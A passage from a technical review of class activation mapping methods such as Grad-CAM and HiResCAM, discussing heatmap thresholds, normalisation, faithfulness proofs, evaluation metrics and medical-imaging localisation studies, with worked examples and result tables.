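| Network trained on the labelled images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |

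The best average gain over CAM was 0.2 points. Choe and colleagues attribute part of the earlier gains to the shape of the heatmaps. HaS and ACoL spread high values more evenly over the object, so at a fixed threshold their boxes are larger than CAM's. At each method's own best threshold, the boxes are about equally good. In the ten-cell example, a method that only halved the doubled peak would raise the IoU at the 30% threshold from 0.5 to 1.0, although both heatmaps give the same perfect mask at a suitable threshold.

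The threshold doesn't fully explain the difference from the published results. Choe and colleagues also attribute it to giving every method the same labelled data and the same training time. They came to regret evaluating each network at the point in training where it localised best, because localisation fluctuates a lot early on. When they evaluated the fully trained networks instead, all five later methods scored below CAM on average, by 0.3 to 2.0 points.

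That second evaluation used MaxBoxAccV2, which averages the results for required IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and considers all the boxes in a mask rather than only the largest. It can give a different result from the older localisation scores. In *Beyond Softmax* (2025), setting negative channel weights to zero slightly lowered those scores for Grad-CAM on a modified ResNet-50 but raised MaxBoxAccV2.

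*MinMaxCAM* (Wang and colleagues, 2021) improves on CAM's heatmaps by adjusting the classifier's weights so that the heatmaps cover more of the object and less of the background. Its MaxBoxAcc on ImageNet was 3.5 points higher than CAM's with VGG-16 and 2.5 points higher with ResNet-50. Each method was scored at its best threshold, so a favourable threshold can't explain these gains.

### When no threshold can recover the object

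A threshold can produce a perfect mask only if every object cell ranks at least as high as every background cell. If the values 0.35 and 0.22 in the ten-cell example were swapped, the best possible IoU would be 0.8, because any threshold low enough to include the object's fourth cell would also include a background cell.

Choe and colleagues prove a lemma that shows why class labels alone may not prevent this. They treat an image as a collection of patches, each showing one cue, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet, or water. Suppose that a method knows the exact probability that an image has the label "duck" given each cue, and uses this probability as the patch's heatmap value. A threshold that separates duck from background then exists if and only if, for every pair of an object cue and a background cue,

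$$\frac{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{object cue})}{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{background cue})}\ge 1$$

If the condition holds, a threshold at the highest background value keeps the whole object. If it fails for some pair, any threshold low enough to keep that object cue also keeps the background cue. (The proof assumes that exact ties have probability zero.)

Water is hard to exclude because it appears in so many photographs of ducks, while the feet are often hidden. Suppose that pictures labelled "duck" supply 90% of the patches showing a head like a duck's, 70% of those showing water, and 60% of those showing feet like a duck's, since geese have similar feet. A threshold of 0.8 keeps only the head. Any threshold low enough to keep the feet as well, such as 0.6, also keeps the water.

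Bayes' rule shows what could help:

$$\frac{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet})}{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})}=\frac{p(\text{feet}\mid\text{duck})}{p(\text{water}\mid\text{duck})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{water})}{p(\text{feet})}$$

Researchers can collect more duck pictures with visible feet, which raises the first factor, or more pictures of water without ducks, which raises the second. If 70 of 100 water patches come from duck pictures, adding 110 water patches from other pictures lowers that share to 70 out of 210, or 33%. Any threshold above 0.33 and up to 0.6 then recovers the whole duck.

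The lemma describes an idealised method that scores each patch separately. A cell in a deep layer responds to much of the image, so a real network could give feet a high value because there is a duck's head above them. But the condition on the ranking applies to any heatmap, and changing the threshold can't fix one that violates it.

### Percentiles instead of the maximum

Bae, Noh and Kim (2020) proposed the percentile rule in *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* because they considered the maximum an unstable reference. In a CNN's last layer, many channels are most active at the same small part of the object. Adding the channels together produces a very high peak there, so a threshold set as a fraction of that peak leaves out the rest of the object.

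In a comparison of two images, the first heatmap had a maximum of 0.239, about three times its 90th percentile of 0.081. The second was flatter, with a maximum of 0.032 and a 90th percentile of 0.024. A threshold at 20% of the maximum kept 23% of the first image and 40% of the second. A threshold at 35% of the 90th percentile kept about 35% of both.

The rule protects only against narrow peaks. If the two highest cells in the ten-cell example both doubled, the 90th percentile would double too, and 35% of it would be 0.56, so the third cell would fall just below the threshold. With small objects, the threshold can instead be too low. When an object covers less than a tenth of the image, the 90th percentile may be a background value, and a threshold set at a fraction of it can include much of the background in the mask. Bae and colleagues restrict the percentile to between 80 and 100 because,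 in images with small objects, even the 80th can be close to zero.

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, tested the rule more widely and found that it can do harm. They argue that the lowest values in a heatmap often cause more trouble than the highest. CAM maps can contain negative values, and min–max normalisation shifts the lowest one to zero. In a map that runs from −0.1 to 0.4, a background cell of 0.05 becomes 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. If a single other cell drops to −0.4, the same background cell becomes 0.45/0.8 = 0.56. One very low cell can therefore brighten the whole background until the box covers nearly the entire image.

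Their own method subtracts a low or middle percentile instead of the minimum, and uses labelled images to choose that percentile for each dataset and network. The table shows CAM's scores averaged over three networks, with the best threshold for each rule. The scores are MaxBoxAccV2 for ImageNet and CUB, and PxAP for OpenImages.

| Normalisation | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | 62.4 | 61.1 | 60.0 |
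| Divide by the maximum only | 63.5 | 62.4 | 61.4 |
| Min–max, with the 90th percentile as the top | 63.6 | 60.2 | 57.2 |
| Subtract a percentile, then divide by the maximum | 64.2 | 64.3 | 60.6 |

Each rule was tested at its own best threshold, so these differences mostly reflect how well a single threshold suits many images. The 90th-percentile rule helped on ImageNet but was the worst choice on the other two datasets. Kim and colleagues recommend choosing the normalisation to fit the dataset.

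Normalisation also affects scores by more than the 0.2-point gain that Choe and colleagues found for the best later method, and it can change the ranking of methods. With the percentile subtracted, HaS scored 67.9 on CUB and CAM scored 64.3. Kim and colleagues therefore accept that methods have improved little since CAM on ImageNet and OpenImages, but not on CUB.

Grad-CAM mostly avoids the problem with negative values because its final ReLU sets them to zero. If at least one cell is zero, min–max normalisation and dividing by the maximum give the same heatmap. Grad-CAM still has the problem with narrow peaks.

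### Averaging over all thresholds

A score at the best threshold shows how well a heatmap can perform, but not how much a poor threshold would lower the score. Cai and Abhayaratne therefore also averaged results over thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Their method, Region-CAM, adds up the positive gradients from several layers, groups pixels with similar features into regions, and gives each region its average value.

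The table gives mean IoU, in percent, for outlines on the PASCAL VOC 2012 training images and top-1 localisation accuracy for boxes on ImageNet. The single-threshold figures for the three older methods come from earlier work.

| Method | Outlines, best threshold | Outlines, average | Boxes, one threshold | Boxes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.8 | 25.6 | 43.6 | 26.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 43.6 | 26.8 | 45.4 | 28.9 |
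| LayerCAM | 54.0 | 26.6 | 47.2 | 27.3 |
| Region-CAM | 60.1 | 38.4 | 51.7 | 35.5 |

At its best threshold, LayerCAM is 9 points ahead of Grad-CAM on outlines. Averaged over all thresholds, its lead shrinks to 1 point, and on boxes it falls behind Grad-CAM++. Cai and Abhayaratne explain that LayerCAM, which here combines several layers, leaves only a few places with high values, so its masks lose much of the object as the threshold rises. There is therefore much less reason to prefer LayerCAM to Grad-CAM for outlines when the threshold has to be guessed.

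The average is also biased, because it gives a threshold of 0.9 as much weight as one of 0.2, although few people would use 0.9. This penalises heatmaps with sharp peaks. For the ten-cell heatmap, the average IoU over all thresholds is 0.60. Doubling the peak lowers the average to 0.42, while the best IoU and PxAP both stay at 1. Region-CAM evens out the values within each region, so the average particularly favours it. Its lead at the best threshold, which this bias doesn't affect, is stronger evidence that its masks are better.

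### A separate threshold for each image

MaxBoxAcc and PxAP both apply the same thresholds to every image, so a set of heatmaps that need different thresholds cannot get a perfect score on either metric. Suppose a dataset consists of the two ten-cell heatmaps, one with the original peak and one with the doubled peak. The first needs a threshold above 0.22 for a perfect mask and the second needs one no higher than 0.175, so no single threshold works for both. PxAP for the pair is 0.986, although each heatmap would score 1 alone.

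In *Background Activation Suppression for Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Semantic Segmentation*, Zhai, Wu and colleagues (2023) choose a threshold for each image without labelled outlines. They make masks at a series of thresholds and give each mask a penalty with two parts. The first part is the activation for the class outside the mask, as a share of the activation for the whole image. The second increases with the area of the mask. They keep the mask with the lowest total, which is a small mask that leaves out little of the evidence for the class.

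A simplified version of this can be applied to the ten cells. Let each cell's value be its contribution to the class, and let the penalty be the share of the total value left outside the mask plus the share of the image inside it. The values add up to 3.25. A mask of four cells leaves out 0.55, so its penalty is 0.55/3.25 + 0.4 = 0.57. The penalty is 0.58 for three cells and 0.60 for five, so minimizing it selects the correct four cells. With the doubled peak, it selects three, giving an IoU of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the fixed threshold of 0.3. The user still has to choose how much weight to give each part of the penalty, and the result depends on that choice.

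On the PASCAL VOC 2012 training images, image-specific thresholds raised CAM's mean IoU from 48.8% to 49.5%. Three improved versions of CAM gained 0.2 to 0.5 points. Zhai and colleagues' own heatmaps improved only from 57.7% to 57.8%, which they attribute to the heatmaps having few ambiguous areas, so that the threshold matters less.

These gains are small, given that Zhai and colleagues found the best threshold varies significantly between images. Either their penalty often misses the best threshold, or using a single threshold lowers the score less on average than individual examples suggest. Replacing CAM's heatmaps with their own raised the score by 8.9 points at a single threshold, so in this test the quality of the heatmap mattered far more than adjusting the threshold to each image.

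### Images without labels

Measures such as MaxBoxAcc find the best threshold by checking masks against labelled objects. This is fair for comparing methods, but someone explaining the prediction for a new, unlabelled photograph can't do it, so the reported accuracy is an upper limit on what that person would get from a single threshold. A threshold tuned on other labelled images may help if those images are similar, though Choe and colleagues found that the best value varies widely between datasets and networks.

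Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, make the same objection to tuning, since labelled boxes are typically unavailable in real use. They use automatically generated boxes instead. On ImageNet and CUB, thresholds and networks selected with these boxes localised objects about as well as those selected with hand-drawn boxes. The method still sets one threshold for a whole dataset.

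People who have labelled boxes may do better to train a network on them than to use them to tune heatmaps. In Choe and colleagues' study, a simple network trained directly on the labelled images scored an average of 75.7, against 64.0 for the best heatmap methods, which used the same images only for tuning. This is a strong argument against tuning heatmaps if the goal is just to find objects. But a separate network doesn't help explain a classifier, because finding the duck in an image doesn't show why the classifier labelled the image "duck".

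Tuning the threshold on labelled objects can even make the explanation worse. In the duck example, the head had a value of 0.9, the water 0.7 and the feet 0.6. If a threshold of 0.8 fits the labelled boxes best, the mask shows only the head. This matches what a person would expect, but it leaves out the water, which influenced the prediction more than the feet did.

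## Whether the highlighted region is what the network used

A heatmap can match an object closely and still misrepresent how the network reached its answer. In the duck example, the mask that shows only the head fits the labelled box but hides the water. Researchers disagree most about whether Grad-CAM faithfully shows what the network used. Critics have constructed cases in which it highlights regions that did not influence the prediction, while defenders cite tests in which the heatmaps change when the network changes.

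### A peak where the gradient is zero

Suppose the target layer has one channel and two cells, with activations [1, 3] and gradients [0.6, 0]. A small change in the right-hand cell has no effect on the class score. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get a channel weight of 0.3, then multiplies the activations by that weight to produce the map [0.3, 0.9]. A threshold at half the maximum keeps only the right-hand cell. No threshold can select the left-hand cell alone, because the right-hand cell has a higher value.

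Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply each activation by its own gradient instead, which gives [0.6, 0]. Their method, HiResCAM, has the same formula as linear approximation, but they add a proof of when the result is exact.

The proof covers networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The class score is then

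$$y^c=\sum_k\sum_i\sum_j w^c_{k,ij}\,A^k_{ij}+b^c$$

Each activation has its own weight, which equals its gradient. HiResCAM's value for a cell is therefore what that cell adds to the score, and the values for all the cells add up to the score minus the bias. If the two-cell example comes from such a network, the score without the bias is 0.6 and the right-hand cell contributes nothing. Grad-CAM's map adds up to 1.2 when it should add up to 0.6.

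The table shows when each method's map, before the ReLU, divides the class score exactly among the cells.

| Target layer and what follows it | Examples | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last feature maps, then global average pooling and one fully connected layer | ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet | exact | exact, same map |
| Last feature maps, then one fully connected layer without pooling | modified ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 | not exact | exact |
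| Last feature maps, then several fully connected layers | VGG-16, AlexNet | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Any earlier layer | all of these networks | no guarantee | no guarantee |

On an ordinary ResNet-50, Grad-CAM is already exact for the feature maps that enter the pooling step, so switching to HiResCAM there changes nothing. The objection that Grad-CAM can highlight regions the network did not use applies to other designs and to earlier layers, and in many of those cases HiResCAM has no guarantee either. Draelos and Carin know of no gradient-based method with a guarantee for every network and layer. For sensitive uses, they recommend choosing a network that HiResCAM's proof covers.

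When the rest of the network isn't linear, a zero gradient doesn't prove that the network ignored an activation. Suppose the score is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is an activation. At x = 2 the score is 1 and the gradient is 0, so a method that multiplies x by its gradient gives it no importance. Yet changing x to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

*Expected Grad-CAM* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem, known as saturation, by averaging gradients over altered versions of the image. As x rises from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 until x reaches 1 and 0 after that. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives the full score of 1. The drawback is that the result also depends on the choice of reference images from which the averaging starts.

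### Better outlines from the less faithful method

Since Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map on a standard ResNet or DenseNet, Draelos and Carin compared them on versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling. They trained both networks on PASCAL VOC 2012 and measured how far each map was from the cells' exact contributions. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the ResNet. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily 0 for every class, because the proof shows that its map is the exact contributions.

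Grad-CAM nevertheless matched the objects' outlines slightly better. With the best threshold for each method, class and network, its mean IoU was 29.4% on the DenseNet and 31.8% on the ResNet, against 28.9% and 29.1% for HiResCAM. HiResCAM did better in some cases, such as birds on the DenseNet, where it scored 31.4% and Grad-CAM 25.4%.

Forty-two online workers also compared 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet without knowing which method had produced each map. For most classes, they more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they judged Grad-CAM's map more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM's in 13%.

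Draelos and Carin suspect that averaging spreads the highlight beyond the places the network used, and that the larger highlight happens to cover more of the object. They conclude that IoU should never be used to test whether an explanation is correct, because a network may rely on something other than the object.

The HiResCAM paper does allow IoU to help assess the network once a map has been proven exact. It takes HiResCAM's low scores as a sign that both networks relied partly on the background and on other objects. This is plausible, but a network that uses only an animal's face would also produce a low IoU, and so would a coarse grid.

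The more faithful map can also make more sense to a person. Draelos and Carin show two lung abnormalities that a network detected in chest CT scans. Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network in the mistaken belief that it used regions outside the lungs.

### A network that can't see the bottom of the image

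Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested faithfulness more directly by building networks that ignore part of every image. They began with a theorem about a small untrained network, which has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max-pooling and a single linear layer. All of its weights are random, except that those connecting the lower half of the grid to the score are zero. If there are more than 20 filters, the average Grad-CAM value of any cell, taken over all random choices of the weights, satisfies

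$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big]\;\ge\;\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m\rVert$$

Here $h\times w$ is the size of the grid before pooling and $h'\times w'$ its size afterwards, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the random weights, and $m$ is the patch of the image the cell covers. The bound is positive unless the patch is completely black, and it does not depend on whether the network uses the cell.

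The theorem is weaker than it may sound. Random channel weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so in about half of such networks the weighted sum in a given cell is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. The average across networks is positive because no negative values remain to offset the positive ones. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the result describes only untrained networks with one linear layer. They add that a single linear layer has been the dominant design since ResNet, but ResNet's pooling gives every cell of a channel the same weight, so a ResNet can't ignore half of its last grid.

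Their experiment with a trained network is more convincing. They took a version of VGG-16 whose first fully connected layer reads a 14×14 grid, and permanently set the weights from the lower nine rows to zero. The five remaining rows lie over the top 80 pixels of the image, but their receptive fields reach further. The fifth row is centred about 72 pixels from the top, and its 196-pixel receptive field extends to about pixel 170, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels (24% of the image) can't affect the prediction. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the restriction.

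The researchers then made two sets of 100 test images, each showing two animals of the same kind, with one of them in the unseen strip. In one set they joined pieces of two photographs, and in the other they used an image generator to depict one animal stacked on another. They scored each heatmap $M$ by

$$\mu=\frac{\lVert M_{\text{unseen}}\rVert}{\lVert M\rVert}$$

where the norm is again the square root of the sum of squares. The table gives 100 times the average score. A faithful method should score 0, and a map with the same value everywhere would score 49.

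| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Ablation-CAM weights a channel by how much the class score falls when that channel is removed, while XGrad-CAM weights it by its average gradient, counting more active cells more heavily. Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that maximize the class score when the heatmap masks the image. EigenCAM shows the dominant pattern in the activations regardless of the class, which may be why it did no better than a uniform map.

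Because $\mu$ is a ratio of norms, squaring the score of 22.7 suggests that the unseen strip held roughly 5% of the map's squared values. The score itself is not the percentage of highlighted importance in the strip. The 5% is modest on average, but the scores varied a lot between images, and the highlight in the strip is easy to see in one of the paper's examples.

The results also suggest that the cause is giving each whole feature map a single weight. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do this too, and they highlighted the strip almost as much as Grad-CAM even though they don't use gradients. With one weight per map, these methods highlight an animal in the strip along with the animal in the region that the network uses. HiResCAM scores zero because the gradients in the lower nine rows are zero. LayerCAM, which the researchers didn't test, would also score zero at this layer because it multiplies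 each activation by its own gradient.

Ordinary networks don't have a band of zero weights, so the experiment shows that this kind of error is possible, but not how large it usually is.

### From a cell to the pixels beneath it

Despite its perfect score, HiResCAM can never highlight some of the pixels that can influence the restricted network's prediction. Its enlarged maps for this network are always blank from pixel row 89 downwards, which is 61% of the image. Only the bottom 24% of the image is invisible to the network, so the blank area includes a strip, 37% of the image, that can influence the prediction.

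The reason is that every CAM overlay assumes an enlarged cell lies over the pixels that drove its activations. HiResCAM's proof shows how much a cell adds to the class score, but not which pixels produced the activations in that cell. An animal's head 130 pixels from the top of the image could raise the activations in the fifth row of the grid, and HiResCAM would then colour an area centred about 72 pixels from the top. The assumption often works reasonably well, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for a particular image.

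This creates a trade-off in choosing the layer. At the end of VGG-16's third block, the receptive field is 40 pixels wide, so the pixels that drove a cell are at most about 20 pixels from its centre in each direction. At the last convolutional layer, they can be 98 pixels away. An earlier layer therefore makes it safer to infer which pixels drove a cell, but the cells' effect on the class score can be calculated exactly only at the end of certain networks, so no layer offers both advantages.

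### What the randomisation tests show

The best-known defence of Grad-CAM is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by Adebayo and colleagues. As Arras and colleagues describe it, the study used two kinds of test. One replaced the trained weights with random ones, and the other retrained the network on the same images with shuffled labels. A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases. Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Grad-CAM failed, as did guided backpropagation, which lets only positive gradients back through the ReLUs.

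Passing these tests rules out a serious fault, because a method that only traced the edges in the image would produce the same map for a trained and an untrained network. But it doesn't show that the map highlights the right places. The tests only compare a method's maps with one another, so Grad-CAM would still pass if every map were turned upside down. The map [0.3, 0.9] from the two-cell example would also change with the weights, although it peaks in a cell with no influence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show the same problem in a real network, where a method that had passed these tests highlighted a region the network couldn't use.

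Randomisation tests and tests with a known answer can disagree. In Arras and colleagues' computer-generated scenes, guided backpropagation put 58% of its heatmap's value on the right object, and Grad-CAM put 9% there. The researchers suspect that a randomised network is too different from the original to show how well a method explains a real prediction. However, a method that favours the right object among a few shapes on a plain grey surface may still depend too much on the edges in an ordinary photograph, so their result doesn't rule out problems with guided backpropagation.

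### Measures that need no labels

Someone choosing a layer for unlabelled photographs can't calculate IoU, and a proof is available only for some networks at one layer. That leaves measures based on altering the image.

One such measure is Average Drop. In its usual form, it multiplies every pixel of the image $X$ by the corresponding value in the heatmap $M$ and records how far the class probability $f$ falls:

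$$\text{AD}=\frac{\max\big(0,\;f(X)-f(X\odot M)\big)}{f(X)}$$

A map with the value 1 everywhere gets a perfect Average Drop (AD) of 0 because it leaves the image unchanged, but it explains nothing. To prevent this, an earlier score called ADCC combines AD with two other measures, complexity and coherency. Complexity is the average value of the map, and coherency is the correlation between the map and a new map computed on the masked image. ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, 1 − complexity and 1 − AD.

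Domeniconi and colleagues found in 2026 that a trivial map can still do well. Their "HalfCAM" has the value 0.5 at every pixel except for one 0 and one 1, and multiplying an image by it merely makes the image darker. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's scores on both Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real CAM methods. The arithmetic shows why. HalfCAM is the same for every image, so its coherency is 1, and its complexity is 0.5. If the darker image lowers the class probability by 10%, then

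$$\text{ADCC}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{1}+\frac{1}{0.5}+\frac{1}{0.9}}=0.73$$

Opti-CAM's result in the unseen-region experiment suggests a related weakness in Average Drop. Opti-CAM tries to keep the class score of the masked image high, which is nearly the same goal as a low Average Drop, yet it put more of its map in the unseen strip than Grad-CAM did. Average Drop does not penalize a map for highlighting pixels that the network ignores.

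These findings don't discredit every result that uses Average Drop. When Qiu and colleagues compared layers of VGG-16, they kept exactly half of each image regardless of the heatmap's values, so neither a map of ones nor HalfCAM would have had this advantage.

ROAD, short for Remove and Debias, uses only the ranking of the pixels. It replaces a share $k$ of them with noisy blends of their surroundings, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important, and compares the class probabilities:

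$$\text{ROAD}=\frac14\sum_{k}\big(f(X_{\text{least},k})-f(X_{\text{most},k})\big),\qquad k=20\%,\,40\%,\,60\%,\,80\%$$

If the ranking is good, the network performs well without the pixels ranked least important and badly without those ranked most important, so the score is high. HalfCAM scores low because it gives nearly all pixels the same rank, which makes the order of removal arbitrary.

The reliance on ranking also means that ROAD can't help with the threshold. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8. This keeps the pixels in the same order, so the ROAD score stayed at 0.71. But it changes a value of 0.1 to

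$$0.1^{1/8}=0.75$$

A mask with a threshold of 0.5 would exclude this pixel before the change and include it afterwards, because a threshold of 0.5 on the new map selects the same pixels as a threshold of 0.004 on the old one. In the ten-cell heatmap from the earlier comparison of threshold rules, a threshold of 0.5 keeps three cells before the change and nine afterwards, and the IoU falls from 0.75 to 0.44.

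Domeniconi and colleagues' own measure, ARCC, replaces Average Drop with ROAD in the harmonic mean:

$$\text{ARCC}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}}+\frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}}$$

ARCC correctly gives HalfCAM a low score. With a ROAD score of 0.02, for example, HalfCAM's ARCC would be 0.06. Applying the power of 1/8 also lowers ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63.

However, that reaction isn't evidence about the right threshold, because the tests of RefineCAM suggested that ARCC tends to favour smaller maps even when the pixels keep the same order.

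ROAD can therefore help compare layers, because different layers rank the pixels differently. To choose a threshold, someone still has to decide how much evidence for the class would justify a larger mask, as they do when setting Zhai and colleagues' penalty.

### Tests in which the answer is known

A label-free measure is only useful if it favours faithful maps. Domeniconi and colleagues checked this with pictures of circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so only the shape could reveal the class, and the networks were about 99% accurate. The researchers could therefore treat the shape's pixels as the region a faithful map should highlight.

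They made heatmaps with ten explanation methods on four networks and compared each map with the shape by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. Of the label-free measures, ARCC agreed best with this similarity and Average Drop agreed worst.

ARCC's lead over ROAD may be partly due to the use of cosine similarity, which is sensitive to the size of the highlighted area. If a shape covers 2% of the picture, a map that highlights everything equally scores only √0.02 = 0.14, and ARCC also penalises such a map. The researchers repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures where maps are scored by removing body parts and observing the network's output. ARCC and ROAD did about equally well there, and Average Drop again came last.

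The shapes test didn't include plain Grad-CAM, and it applied CAM methods only at the end of each network's shallowest stage. Its results support using ROAD or ARCC to compare methods at one layer, but they don't show that either measure can be used to find the most faithful layer.

The most direct evidence on plain Grad-CAM comes from Arras and colleagues' CLEVR-XAI scenes. Grad-CAM put 9% of its heatmap's total value on the right object. That is better than chance, since the object covers 2.6% of the image on average, but far below the score of layer-wise relevance propagation.

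The coarse grid can't fully explain this gap. If a heatmap had one bright cell and the object covered it, about 56% of the value would still fall within that cell after bilinear enlargement. Grad-CAM also often failed to separate objects from the empty surface around them. It put 32% of its value on objects of any kind, compared with 96% for layer-wise relevance propagation.

The network may have used evidence outside the target object, such as its shadow, so Arras and colleagues also scored colour questions separately, because their answer is visible only on the object itself. Grad-CAM still scored only 9%. In complex questions, which can involve several objects, it put 15% of its value on the objects that the question singles out.

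These scores are a strong reason to be cautious about using Grad-CAM on this kind of network, which combines every pair of cells with the question before its final layers. They don't contradict the proof for networks with global average pooling and one linear classifier.

### A benchmark with conflicting measures

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared Grad-CAM with ten other explanation methods. They used ImageNet and ten collections of medical images, with three networks: ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base and CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Each method received a rank on six measures:

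- Insertion and deletion restore or remove pixels in order of importance and track the class probability, much like the two tests of Poly-CAM.
- PIC and AIC restore the most important regions of a blurred image and track the class probability and whether the prediction is correct.
- Infidelity checks whether the heatmap predicts the effect of small random changes to the image.
- Sensitivity measures how much the heatmap itself changes when the image changes slightly.

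With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of the eleven methods (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165, where lower is better). Its broad patches probably explain both results. Restoring a patch reveals a recognisable piece of the object sooner than restoring scattered pixels does. Removing a patch leaves the rest of the picture intact, whereas scattered deletions damage all of it.

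If this explanation is right, insertion will tend to favour coarse maps from deep layers and deletion finer maps from shallow ones. A researcher could then justify either layer by choosing the measure that favours it. Arras and colleagues also warn that the altered images used in such tests may look unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to them may be unreliable.

Averaging the ranks doesn't resolve the conflict. Kowsar and colleagues report that Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 had the best average rank of all the methods on ImageNet (2.67) and the worst on CT scans (7.78). But the benchmark's supplementary tables list its ImageNet average as 4.50, behind guided backpropagation's 3.83, and ranking the methods on the individual scores confirms the 4.50. PIC and AIC have identical values in every row of the ImageNet tables, so the average counts the same result twice. Grad-CAM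 ranked first on that result, and counting it only once would worsen the method's average rank to 5.2.

Grad-CAM's ranking over all the image collections also depended on the network. It came first on ViT-Base, second on CLIP and fourth on ResNet-50. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere and that users should choose one to suit their network and type of image. Their benchmark doesn't compare layers or thresholds, so it doesn't show whether a different layer would have improved Grad-CAM's results on CT scans. It also includes only images that the networks classified correctly, which makes the scores easier to interpret but leaves out the mistakes that people often most want a heatmap to explain.

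## What users can rely on in practice

Studies of medical images give doctors little reason to use a heatmap to locate disease or to tell when the classifier is wrong. Heatmaps have a better record of giving a first hint that a network relies on the wrong part of the picture, a task that needs less precision.

### How three studies made their masks

Medical studies often use the Dice score, which is twice the area that two regions share, divided by the sum of their areas. It runs from 0 to 1 like IoU but is higher for a partial match. An IoU of 0.33 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.5.

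*RadImageNet* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared networks pretrained on 1.35 million medical scans with the same networks pretrained on ImageNet. After further training, each network classified thyroid and breast lesions in ultrasound images as malignant or benign. The paper lists a target layer for each of four networks: conv_7b_ac for Inception-ResNet-v2, conv5_block3_out for ResNet-50, relu for DenseNet-121 and mixed10 for InceptionV3. In the standard Keras versions of these networks, all four names refer to the feature maps that enter global average pooling, so the choice of layer is consistent across networks.

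The Grad-CAM masks kept pixels with values above 180, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255, which would put the threshold at 71% of the maximum. On thyroid images, the average Dice score was 0.29 with medical pretraining and 0.18 with ImageNet pretraining. On breast images, the scores were 0.16 and 0.14.

Koparir, Tarakci Gencer and Sengur (2026), in *Deep Learning-Assisted Quality Control of Histology Teaching Slides*, trained networks to spot folded tissue on microscope slides. They used the last convolutional layer and kept the top 20% of values in each heatmap as the mask. Over 29 images, the Dice score was 0.24 and the IoU 0.14, and the heatmap's peak fell inside the fold 41% of the time. Their threshold rule limits the score any heatmap can reach. If a fold covers 5% of the image, a mask covering 20% can reach an IoU of at most 0.25 and a Dice score of at most 0.40, even if it contains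 the whole fold.

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Morphology-Enhanced CAM-Guided SAM for Weakly Supervised Breast Lesion Segmentation*, trained a DenseNet-121 to tell benign breast lesions from normal tissue. Grad-CAM had a Dice score of 0.36 at thresholds of 180, 190 and 200, but could not segment the lesions at all at 210. This is odd, because a heatmap scaled to run from 0 to 255 always has some pixels above 210. The researchers may have scaled the maps differently, or a later step may have lowered the peaks.

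| Task | Target layer | Threshold | Grad-CAM's Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid ultrasound, malignant or benign | input to global average pooling | above 180 | 0.29 |
| Breast ultrasound, malignant or benign | input to global average pooling | above 180 | 0.16 |
| Microscope slides, folded or clean | last convolutional layer | top 20% of values | 0.24 |
| Breast ultrasound, benign lesion or normal | end of DenseNet-121 | 180, 190 or 200 | 0.36 |

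The two breast studies appear to draw on the same collection of 780 images, yet one score is more than double the other. The gap doesn't show that one study had better heatmaps, because the studies differed in other ways. Yue and colleagues left out malignant lesions and images with incomplete outlines, while Mei and colleagues averaged over 24 training set-ups, some of which probably worked poorly. The networks were also trained for different tasks. Any part of a lesion shows that the tissue isn't normal, but only some parts may show that the lesion is malignant.

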